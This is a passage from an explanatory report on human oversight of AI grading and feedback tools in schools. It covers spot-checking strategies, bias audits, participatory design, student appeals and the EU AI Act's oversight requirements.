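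One practice session at the start may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed suggestions from an AI system, and the accuracy of the first few had no strong or lasting effect on them. Their general attitude to AI mattered more. People who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and sceptics more often changed suggestions that were right. The practice set should therefore include plenty of correct scores as well as errors, and teachers should get new sets from time to time.

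When teachers can check only some of the real scores, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) supports checking those of students close to a grade boundary. Claude Code's total scores on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with human scores but were 0.68 marks too high on average. A correlation doesn't reveal a constant error like this, and hardly anyone would notice it on a single exam. The error matters mainly to students whose grade depends on a single mark. In a classroom, the equivalent of a grade boundary might be the score below which a teacher goes over a topic again.

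The workshop graders' idea of checking very low and very high scores works less well if a model pulls marks towards the middle. The best and worst essays then get ordinary marks, so a teacher who checks only the extremes will miss them. Checking only low-confidence marks would also miss some errors, since a model can be confidently wrong. So some of the checking time should go to answers picked at random. Given what the FeedbackWriter assistants said, it would also make sense to check more of the points the AI awarded than of the points it withheld. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* suggests showing assistants how often people have overruled the AI on each line of the rubric, which would help them decide where to look.

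For exams, OpRaise describes a stricter arrangement in which a human and the AI mark every essay separately, and a large difference between their marks leads to a review. This saves no marking time, but it uses the AI to catch human mistakes as well. OpRaise also advises universities to test a model on their own essays first, because its accuracy varied so much between the three universities in the study.

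Detecting bias between groups of students requires a pooled audit, which combines answers from many classes. In one kind, used in *Marked Pedagogies*, auditors run the same answers through the tool with different descriptions of the student. This works even if the school has no records of students' backgrounds, but it can't detect bias that comes from how students really write. A second kind can, by comparing the AI's scores with exact human scores for different groups of real students. It requires hundreds of human-scored answers from each group, which a school district or the tool's maker could collect but most schools could not.

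An audit's results also apply only to the model tested. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed very little bias in its advice about students, while Grok's advice varied markedly with their social class. All the models became more biased when they had less information about the student. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and even the direction of bias changed between versions of a model. Whoever runs the audit should therefore keep the answers and repeat the audit alongside the regression test after each model update.

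## How much control do teachers and students have over the tool?

In CoTAL, teachers and students can object to a score, but researchers choose which scores the teachers see and write the changes to the prompt themselves. Cohn and colleagues call this participatory design, a term from a movement that wanted to give factory workers real power over the computers their employers were installing. Teachers and students who critique an AI grader usually have much less power over it than the movement wanted for workers.

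### Where participatory design came from

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when researchers and trade unions examined the computer systems that managers were bringing into factories. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, describe a Norwegian factory where a new planning system was bound to cause more overtime. The system's shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look up the state of production. Making the interface easier to use would not have solved either problem, because both concerned whose interests the system served.

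The workers' influence came mainly from their unions, which sat on the projects' steering committees and could negotiate with employers. New laws also gave them some help. Ehn explains in *Scandinavian Design* that from 1977 Swedish employers had to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, but the employer decided if the talks failed. Ehn's group sided openly with the workers. They thought that taking part in design was not enough, because workers and managers wanted different things and good analysis would not change that.

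The best-known project, Utopia, ran from 1981 to 1984 and designed newspaper technology with graphic workers. Its partnership with a commercial manufacturer failed, but its hands-on design methods spread widely. The political aim faded as the unions weakened. Bødker and Kyng complain that designers now often collect users' ideas without letting users influence anything important about a product. A teachers' union could still negotiate over a grading tool, but eleven-year-old students have no comparable organization to represent them.

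### Being asked and being able to decide

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American official, described a ladder of citizen participation that ran from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation about halfway up because officials could listen to citizens without having to act on what they heard. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on this ladder and later work to describe four modes of participation in AI.

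| Mode | What people do | Example with a grading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Students say whether comments are too harsh |
| Include | Discuss options that designers have set | Teachers debate two versions of a rubric |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Teachers draft rubric lines, and designers choose among them |
| Own | Run the process and decide the result | Teachers and students decide what to change, and whether to use AI at all |

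Delgado and colleagues then examined 80 research projects that described their AI design as participatory. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. None of the projects let participants rule out AI, partly because a project that had dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in the researchers' search for papers about designing it.

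Critics use the term "pseudo-participation" when people only choose between or evaluate options that designers have already set. They worry that this gives a product legitimacy without giving participants any power. If a school announces that its teachers co-designed an AI grader, parents will find the grader harder to challenge, even if the teachers spent only an hour commenting on its tone. This can happen even when designers mean well. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports that project owners kept "unparalleled authority" over how people took part, despite intending to empower them.

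Some of the designers Delgado and colleagues interviewed replied that a little participation is still worth having. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was "better than nothing". The Writing Analytics Tool gives this view some support, because instructors' comments changed the design even though they had no vote on it. But two hours of comments can't show that teachers approve of a tool, and nobody should present them as approval. Designers could avoid much of the problem by telling participants at the start what they can change, and afterwards which requests were turned down and why.

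More control isn't always better, and Delgado and colleagues don't argue that every project should aim for ownership. A student who hasn't yet learned what a fair test is shouldn't decide what earns 4 points on Morgan's question, but could reasonably have a say in whether the comment comes from a chatbot or a teacher.

### Who decides what in CoTAL

Teachers have the most control at the start of CoTAL, when they write the questions and rubrics with the researchers, which counts as collaboration in this scheme. In the later critique, the researchers in the published study only consulted teachers and students, and decided themselves which requests to adopt.

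The teachers influenced the tool, since several of their requests went into Inquizzitor's prompt, but they couldn't choose which answers to discuss. Given the choice, a teacher might have brought in a strong student's answer with a surprisingly low score. Teachers could pick half the sample, and researchers could select the other half at random to show how the model usually performs.

### Teachers who write the prompts

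Teachers had more direct control in the Washington pilot of Colleague AI, where they wrote prompts for the platform's conversation tool. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed 77 activities that 16 teachers ran with 878 students. The tool had three layers: a language model, a general prompt by the researchers, and the teacher's own instructions. A teacher could, for example, tell the AI to act as a coach or to ask one question at a time.

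The teachers' instructions seem to have made a difference. When a teacher told the AI not to give direct answers, it gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations, compared with 16.2% otherwise. The comparison wasn't randomised, so different tasks could explain part of the gap. Teachers couldn't edit the researchers' prompt, and they knew it already discouraged direct answers, but about a fifth of their own prompts repeated the rule. They seem to have been right to repeat it, since the researchers' prompt alone didn't reliably prevent final answers.

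But teachers didn't always get the result they wanted by writing the prompt. When they aimed for strategic thinking, such as analysing an argument, 46% of the conversations fell short of it. Students also had some influence. The AI gave direct answers in 26.1% of conversations where students asked for them outright, and in 12.5% of the others.

Students had no formal say in the prompts, but they could decline to use the AI and do an equivalent task instead. Teachers could refuse too, and three of the 21 recruited teachers never used the tool in class because it didn't fit what they were teaching. Being able to refuse gives people some power even when they aren't consulted. The researchers describe teacher-written prompts as a promising way to control AI, but two of the six worked for the company behind the platform.

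This arrangement works better for discussion than for scoring. A teacher who notices a poor conversation can rewrite the prompt for the next class, but a new scoring prompt needs to be tested against human scores before anyone relies on it.

### Companies that ask teachers for advice

With commercial products, the company usually decides. Leanlab's *Humans in the Loop* describes work with five education companies between January and August 2024. More than 40 teachers helped write the research questions, tried the products in class and said what was wrong with them. Leanlab's researchers turned the comments into recommendations, and the companies chose what to do about them.

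Teachers pointed out that one tool didn't support students with weaker writing skills, who needed the most help. Leanlab recommended adding more support for them. Some companies made changes while a study was still running, and one teacher was pleased that participants were "not just shouting into the void".

This is a good argument for consultation, because a company can change a product for every school that uses it. But Leanlab sells these studies to companies, and it gives examples of accepted suggestions without saying how many the companies rejected. A teacher whose suggestion isn't adopted can only stop using the product, and may not be free to do that if the school district has bought it.

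### Students who write the rules

In *Participatory, not Punitive*, Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) gave students a larger role. Eight graduate design students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, drafted rules for AI use in three workshops. Two fellow students led the workshops with no faculty present. The course instructor, also one of the researchers, could see transcripts only after the student leaders removed identifying details.

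The students had reason to want this protection. Several said they had broken their courses' AI rules and had hesitated to ask what the rules allowed, in case asking sounded like a confession.

Most of the resulting rules concern students' own use of AI, but one applies directly to grading. The group argued that if students have to disclose their use of AI, instructors should too, including in grading. A consultation run by instructors could easily have missed this. The topic came from a list of 24 that the student leaders had prepared, though, partly from their own experience, and the participants added only one more.

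The research team cut the students' 40 draft rules to ten by merging similar ones and checking them against published research. The students then tried the rules on a design task. One student found a 50% limit on AI-generated work too rigid, because it treated using AI to save time on layout the same as letting it do the thinking. The instructor adopted the rules the next time the course ran. This was collaboration in Delgado and colleagues' terms, because the students created the options, but the researchers made the shortlist and the instructor could have refused it.

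### When a student disputes a score

Teachers and students wanted different things from Inquizzitor. The teachers asked that it keep its scores when students argued, and students did argue, especially at first. Cohn and colleagues used a language model to classify every message Inquizzitor sent.

| Task | Messages | Agent refused to change a score | Agent changed a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,259 | 16.8% | 1.1% |
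| Debugging | 1,157 | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Engineering | 997 | 4.6% | 0% |

The agent changed a score in fewer than 1% of all messages, usually because a student had manipulated it. But most messages weren't about changing a score. The percentages imply about 340 refusals and 25 changes, so the agent changed the score in roughly 7% of the messages where a change was at issue. That is still firm, and the teachers had good reason to want it to be. If arguing worked, the most persistent students would get the best scores, and the scores would no longer measure understanding.

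Holding firm is right only if the score was right. On the test answers, Inquizzitor's score differed from the human score in 14% to 28% of cases, depending on the task. If the same rates applied to all 282 assessments, a person would have changed about 60 of the scores. If half of those were too low, about 30 would have justified a complaint. Most of the differences were probably small, but 30 is more than Cohn and colleagues suggest when they call scoring errors rare.

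The agent had no way to check whether a complaint was justified, so it could only reject the complaint or accept it. One student who was refused a higher score replied with an emoji and "pizza", then later came back to ask about next steps. Students tried to change their scores less often with each task, and Cohn and colleagues suspect they had learned that they were unlikely to succeed. Students with valid complaints would have learned this too, which may be why one called the agent "a bit stubborn". The researchers plan to add a way to verify complaints.

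### What an appeal would need

Suppose Inquizzitor makes the mistake that GPT-4 made on Morgan's question, and gives 1 point instead of 2 to a student who described a trade-off without naming a constraint. The student should be able to press a button and point to the words that deserve the extra point. The agent could help find the relevant line of the rubric, but it shouldn't decide the appeal, because it would be judging its own score and a persuasive student could win without a good case.

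A teacher should decide an appeal without first seeing the AI's score or the student's argument. Schools could adapt the Washington conversation tool, which lets students call their teacher into a conversation by typing "@" and gives the teacher a summary with one click. For an appeal, the summary would have to hide the AI's score until the teacher had entered their own.

A student who disputes a score needs a decision and a reason while the class is still on the topic. Until then, the tool could mark the score as disputed. Some collective agreements gave Swedish unions a stronger right, under which the union's interpretation of a disputed point held until negotiations settled it. Schools shouldn't copy this for formative assessment, since it could mean telling a student that a misconception is correct.

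It is harder to decide whether an appeal should be able to lower a score. Students with doubts will keep quiet if they risk losing marks, much as the design students avoided asking about the rules, but scores will drift upwards if appeals can only raise them. For a formative task, the best compromise is probably to explain any further mistakes without lowering the recorded score, because the explanation matters more than the score.

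When a student wins an appeal, someone should look for other answers with the same scoring error. In this example, they could search the explanations for the phrase "by name" and rescore the matching answers. Otherwise, only students confident enough to appeal would get their points back.

Handling student appeals would take teachers far less time than reviewing every assessment. If students appealed one in ten of the 282 assessments and each appeal took three minutes, the teachers would need about an hour and a half in total, compared with about 14 hours to review them all at the same speed. An appeal route would be worth having even where the law doesn't require one.

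### Who is missing

The CoTAL study could use work only from students who agreed to take part and whose parents had consented. This rule is proper for research, but families who refuse may differ from those who agree, and a school that adopts the tool could also use it to score the children of families who refused. The focus group also left out students who were absent that day. Before using the tool more widely, a school could ask all its students for anonymous comments as part of ordinary teaching, without passing the comments to researchers.

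The CoTAL and Inquizzitor studies describe their students by gender and ethnicity, but not by disability. The model might mark down a dictated answer for odd punctuation or misheard words, and a student who uses a screen reader might find a long explanation especially tiring. CoTAL also collected students' opinions in a written survey, which suits those who write easily. Researchers could let students answer aloud, or sit with them while they read the feedback.

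Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that their Inquizzitor results come from English-speaking sixth-graders. The Maryland project suggests what other students might add, since four of its eight participants, and one of the student leaders, were still learning English. Under the group's rules, English learners should be encouraged to have AI refine their writing and to ask it to explain the changes so that they learn from them. One student who didn't take part in the workshops warned in an interview that learners might accept wording that didn't match what they meant. A grading tool could offer explanations in a student's first language, but designers probably won't know whether students want this unless they ask.

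People who dislike AI are also easy to leave out. Seki and colleagues interviewed two students who had stayed out of the workshops because of their views on AI or their schedules, and both questioned rules that the group had supported. Without those interviews, the researchers would have heard mostly from students who already used AI.

Children have less standing than any of these adults. One designer told Delgado and colleagues that children affected by a public-sector project were stakeholders but had no agency, because the law didn't let them make decisions. Students also depend on their teacher for grades, so they may not want to criticise a tool the teacher has chosen. Eleven-year-olds need an adult to run their workshops, but it could be someone who doesn't grade them and who passes on their comments without names.

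### The teachers' time

Controlling the tool takes time, and teachers have little to spare. The Washington pilot held weekly meetings for its teachers and paid them by the hour. Even so, five of the 21 teachers never used the conversation tool with students, two of them because they didn't finish setting it up. The Maryland workshops took 11 hours for each of the eight students, who were paid $1,760 in total.

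Involving participants in scoring answers and writing prompts, as Cohn and colleagues plan, would take much more time. A teacher who spent two minutes on each answer would need more than five hours to score the about 160 answers to a single CoTAL task, before any discussion or work on the prompt. Scoring all seven of the curriculum's assessments would take about 37 hours. Teachers could score a smaller sample and concentrate on the answers they disagree about, leaving the rest to the researchers.

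Bødker and Kyng warn that people often come to see participation as tiresome extra work that does little for their own goals. Teachers are more likely to keep critiquing the tool if they can see what changed as a result, and if the school gives them time to do it. Otherwise, most of the criticism will come from teachers who like the tool enough to critique it in their own time.

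## Does critique count as human oversight, in theory and in law?

Whether critique counts as oversight depends on what the oversight is for. Teachers and students can do much of the work of improving an AI feedback tool by critiquing it, but their critique comes too early or too late to protect the student whose answer the tool is scoring now. European law requires someone who can overrule the tool while it is in use, though apparently only when its results count towards grades or other important decisions about a student.

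### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and argue that a person must meet four conditions to do it effectively.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a problem and choose the right response. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or bored person may lack. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the situation.

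On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If a school holds teachers responsible for AI grades but gives them no time to read the answers, it can blame the teachers for errors, but the grades are no safer. People in this position seem to notice that they lack knowledge and control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

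It is debatable whether critique counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by a person who can usually influence the system or its effects, for example by stopping it, reversing a decision or adjusting its parameters. They exclude engineering decisions, but rewriting a prompt could be either an engineering decision or an adjustment. They also accept that other definitions are possible. Critique easily fits the broader usage that Faas and colleagues describe, in which people can oversee a system while designing it, while it runs or when inspecting it afterwards. The four conditions are useful under either definition, since Sterz and colleagues think they apply to many roles in building and running AI.

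### How teachers and students measure up

| Condition | Teacher in a critique session | Teacher in a live lesson | Student in a critique session | Student in a live lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Over later answers, if designers act | Over today's scores, if the software allows it | Over later answers, if designers act | Can object, or ignore a comment |
| Epistemic access | Good, with the rubric and time to read | Good for one answer, poor for a whole class | Good on tone and clarity, weaker on accuracy | Weak on accuracy, as the topic is still new |
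| Self-control | Good if the session is short | Weaker with constant interruptions | Good if the session is short | Varies |
| Fitting intentions | Usually good | Good, but the teacher also wants to finish | Mixed, as students may want more points | Mixed, for the same reason |

Causal power is the main difference between the two settings. Suppose a tool scores answers from 160 students on Monday, and a fault gives eight of them (5%) the wrong score. Teachers find the fault in a critique session on Thursday, and the designers release a tested correction the following week. The correction helps the next class, but the eight students benefit only if someone rescores their work. An earlier session would shorten the delay, but the tool would still have given Monday's scores before anyone criticised them.

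Critics may have less power than they think, even over later answers. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A focus group is in much the same position if the designers have no duty to respond to it. CoTAL's researchers adopted several of their participants' requests, so the participants had some influence, but they weren't entitled to it.

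A teacher in a live lesson, by contrast, may have every right to correct a score but can't read 25 students' conversations with an AI at once. The software could help by holding back some results until the teacher has seen them. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that can help an overseer, along with practice on the system's errors and a chance to judge each case before seeing the AI's output.

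Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as a practical matter. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, nobody can oversee the fleet effectively. A teacher checking a long run of mostly correct scores faces a similar problem. Critique has an advantage here, because a teacher can concentrate on 20 answers for an hour more easily than on hundreds over a term.

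Good intentions can also conflict with a person's other duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Teachers who check AI grades want them to be right, but they also adopted the tool to save time. Researchers who critique their own system want to find its faults but also to publish good results. So it helps to include some critics who gain nothing from the tool's success.

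Holding overseers to account can make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also discourage them from acting. If people have to file a report whenever they overrule the system, they may leave errors uncorrected. A school that asks teachers to explain each score they change should also ask them to explain some of the scores they accept, so that agreeing with the AI isn't always less work.

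A critique session meets the conditions fairly well as a way to improve the tool. *Don't blame me* suggests that limited knowledge and influence may matter less when the purpose is better performance than when it is to prevent ethical harm. To prevent harm to a particular student, someone must be able to see and change that student's result. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough for an overseer to overrule a recommendation and then report the problem to the software's maker. In a school, that would mean reviewing each answer where the result matters and bringing any errors to the critique sessions.

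Some critics doubt that naming an overseer achieves much. Sterz and colleagues discuss Green, who cites evidence that people often supervise AI badly and worries that their presence makes a flawed system look legitimate. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The four conditions don't answer this objection, because they describe what an overseer needs without showing that any particular teacher has it. A school could test its teachers by planting errors in a practice set before it starts using the tool.

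### When a grading tool is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. For a grading tool, the provider is usually the company that makes it and the deployer is usually the school. The Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so an American company must comply if it sells a grader to schools in France. The Act does not govern how a school in Tennessee uses the same product.

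The Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to evaluate learning outcomes. That description could easily cover every tool in the research on AI feedback. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret it more narrowly, as covering only evaluations that contribute to a summative assessment and so affect a student's educational path. The Commission's guidance page on the Act, *Education and vocational training*, gives examples for schools.

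| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Grades tests or quizzes that count towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| Gives feedback during a course, and its reports also inform end-of-term grades | Yes |
| Recommends whether a student should join a beginner or an advanced class | Yes, under a separate entry on the list |
| Gives feedback on pronunciation that teachers don't use for grading | No |
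| Checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording or conflicts with the rubric | No, under an exemption |
| Calculates an average from a student's existing grades | No, under an exemption |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' past grading for a person to investigate | No, under an exemption |

By this reading, a European school could use a tool like Inquizzitor for practice without it being high-risk, but the same software would become high-risk if it were also intended to inform grades. A school could start using it that way without noticing, for example if teachers routinely consulted the practice scores when unsure which grade to put on a report. Schools should therefore decide before term starts whether the scores will count towards grades, and tell the teachers and the company.

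Under the exemptions, software that looks for ambiguous lines in a rubric can help teachers prepare for a critique session without counting as high-risk, provided the teacher makes the final decision. But the Commission says no exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses their personal data to evaluate them or predict things about them.

A promise that teachers will review the grades doesn't remove a tool from the high-risk list. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft guidelines classify a system by its purpose and area of use, which human involvement doesn't change. Review is part of complying with the rules for high-risk systems.

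The Commission's exclusion of feedback is sensible, but a court might read the Act more broadly. The Commission mainly argues that the Act is meant for decisions that can shape a person's education and career, which a comment on a practice question rarely does. But the Act's wording covers evaluations whose results steer a student's learning, and formative feedback is meant to do that. The draft guidelines also mention recommending remedial lessons as one use of an evaluation, yet exclude systems that adjust the difficulty of lessons to a student's performance.

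### What the Act requires for grades that count

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as the circumstances require. The classroom examples below are only illustrations.

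| The overseer must be able to | Example in a school | Can critique help? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it tends to give points for vague answers | Yes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practise on scores that include planted errors | Yes |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached the score | Yes |
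| Disregard, overrule or reverse a result | Change a 1 to a 2 before it counts towards a grade | Only by showing where to look |
| Stop the system | Switch it off and mark the test by hand | Only by showing when to stop |

Critique mostly gives teachers knowledge, but Article 14 also requires that people have power over the system's results while it is in use. A school that held excellent critique sessions but let nobody change a grade would not meet this requirement.

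It would be risky for a company to rely only on an on-screen warning to meet the provision on automation bias. The provision refers to awareness, but the Act requires the oversight as a whole to be effective, and research on teachers who review wrong scores gives little reason to trust warnings alone. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when people are prone to many other biases. For a grading tool, an obvious one is anchoring on the AI's score.

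Another gap they notice is that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. This matters in grading because a teacher who sees only the score and the explanation can't tell whether the model received the student's actual answer. If software has transcribed a student's handwriting or speech, the teacher needs the original as well. Otherwise, a transcription error will look like a mistake by the student.

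Under Article 26, the school itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the system's logs and tell students that the system is used to help make decisions about them. The authority requirement rules out a panel of students as the responsible overseers, as well as a teaching assistant who can comment on a grade but not change it. They can still report faults to someone who has that authority.

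Nobody yet knows exactly how much oversight will satisfy the Act. European standards bodies are supposed to write technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply, but missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, a school can at least ask a supplier how it meets each of the five points in Article 14 and check that the override works.

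### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave schools more time by postponing the original Act's duties for high-risk educational systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

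The rule on design changes could discourage companies from acting on critique. A company with an older grading tool might refuse a worthwhile revision for fear of losing its exemption. Adding a line to a prompt that tells the model to ignore the order in which students list their answers probably would not count as a significant change. Replacing the language model or adding a new kind of grade is more likely to count. Companies would have less reason to hesitate if the Commission gave examples of changes to prompts and rubrics that do not affect the exemption.

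EU data protection law already limits decisions made solely by automated means, and the Commission notes that systems that evaluate students may make such decisions. A school that lets AI alone decide final grades could therefore be breaking that law well before December 2027.

The Act also has an AI literacy duty that covers feedback-only tools. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people they will use it on. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in 2026, so a school doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A critique session would be a good way to meet the duty, since teachers would learn about the errors of the tool they use.

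The 2026 amendments also allow providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as students' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, though this remains optional for feedback-only tools. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Auditors should therefore start with tests that use invented descriptions of students. If they then compare real groups of students, they must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

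### Dividing the work

A well-documented critique loop would be most useful to the provider. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, look for bias, run a quality management system and monitor their products after release. They can use complaints and overruled scores to identify risks to investigate, and regression tests to check whether a correction worked. A school that builds its own grader on a general-purpose model may also count as a provider, and would then need these records itself.

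On Morgan's question, the model wrongly refused 2 points to a student who had not mentioned a constraint "by name". A useful record of this mistake would contain the student's answer, with the name removed, and the scores that two teachers gave it independently. It would also include the old and new versions of the prompt, how many test scores the edit corrected and how many it made wrong, the date, and who approved the release. If the same complaint came back after a model update, the designers could see what they had tried before. An inspector could see that the school or company had acted on a known fault.

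The record should include complaints that led to no change. If designers keep only the complaints they acted on, nobody can tell whether they ignored a serious warning. The record should also include the results of checks that critics can't do themselves, such as comparisons between groups of students across many classes.

Critique doesn't replace a person with authority over each grade that counts. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that this person can overrule any result and that the oversight is effective, but it doesn't expressly require them to read every answer. A company could therefore argue that checking a sample is enough. That argument is weak for grades that affect a student's future, because a teacher can't overrule an error they haven't seen and a student may not know enough to report it. The safer policy is for a teacher to decide each of these grades after reading the work,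 preferably before seeing the AI's score.

This is practical if few of the scores count. Suppose students complete CoTAL's seven formative tasks and then take a one-question final test. Reviewing the final test would take about a seventh as long as reviewing all the practice tasks. The school could rely on the critique loop, random checks and student appeals for the practice tasks, and have a teacher decide every score on the final test. If the school later wanted to use the practice scores to settle a borderline grade, a teacher would first have to read those answers too.
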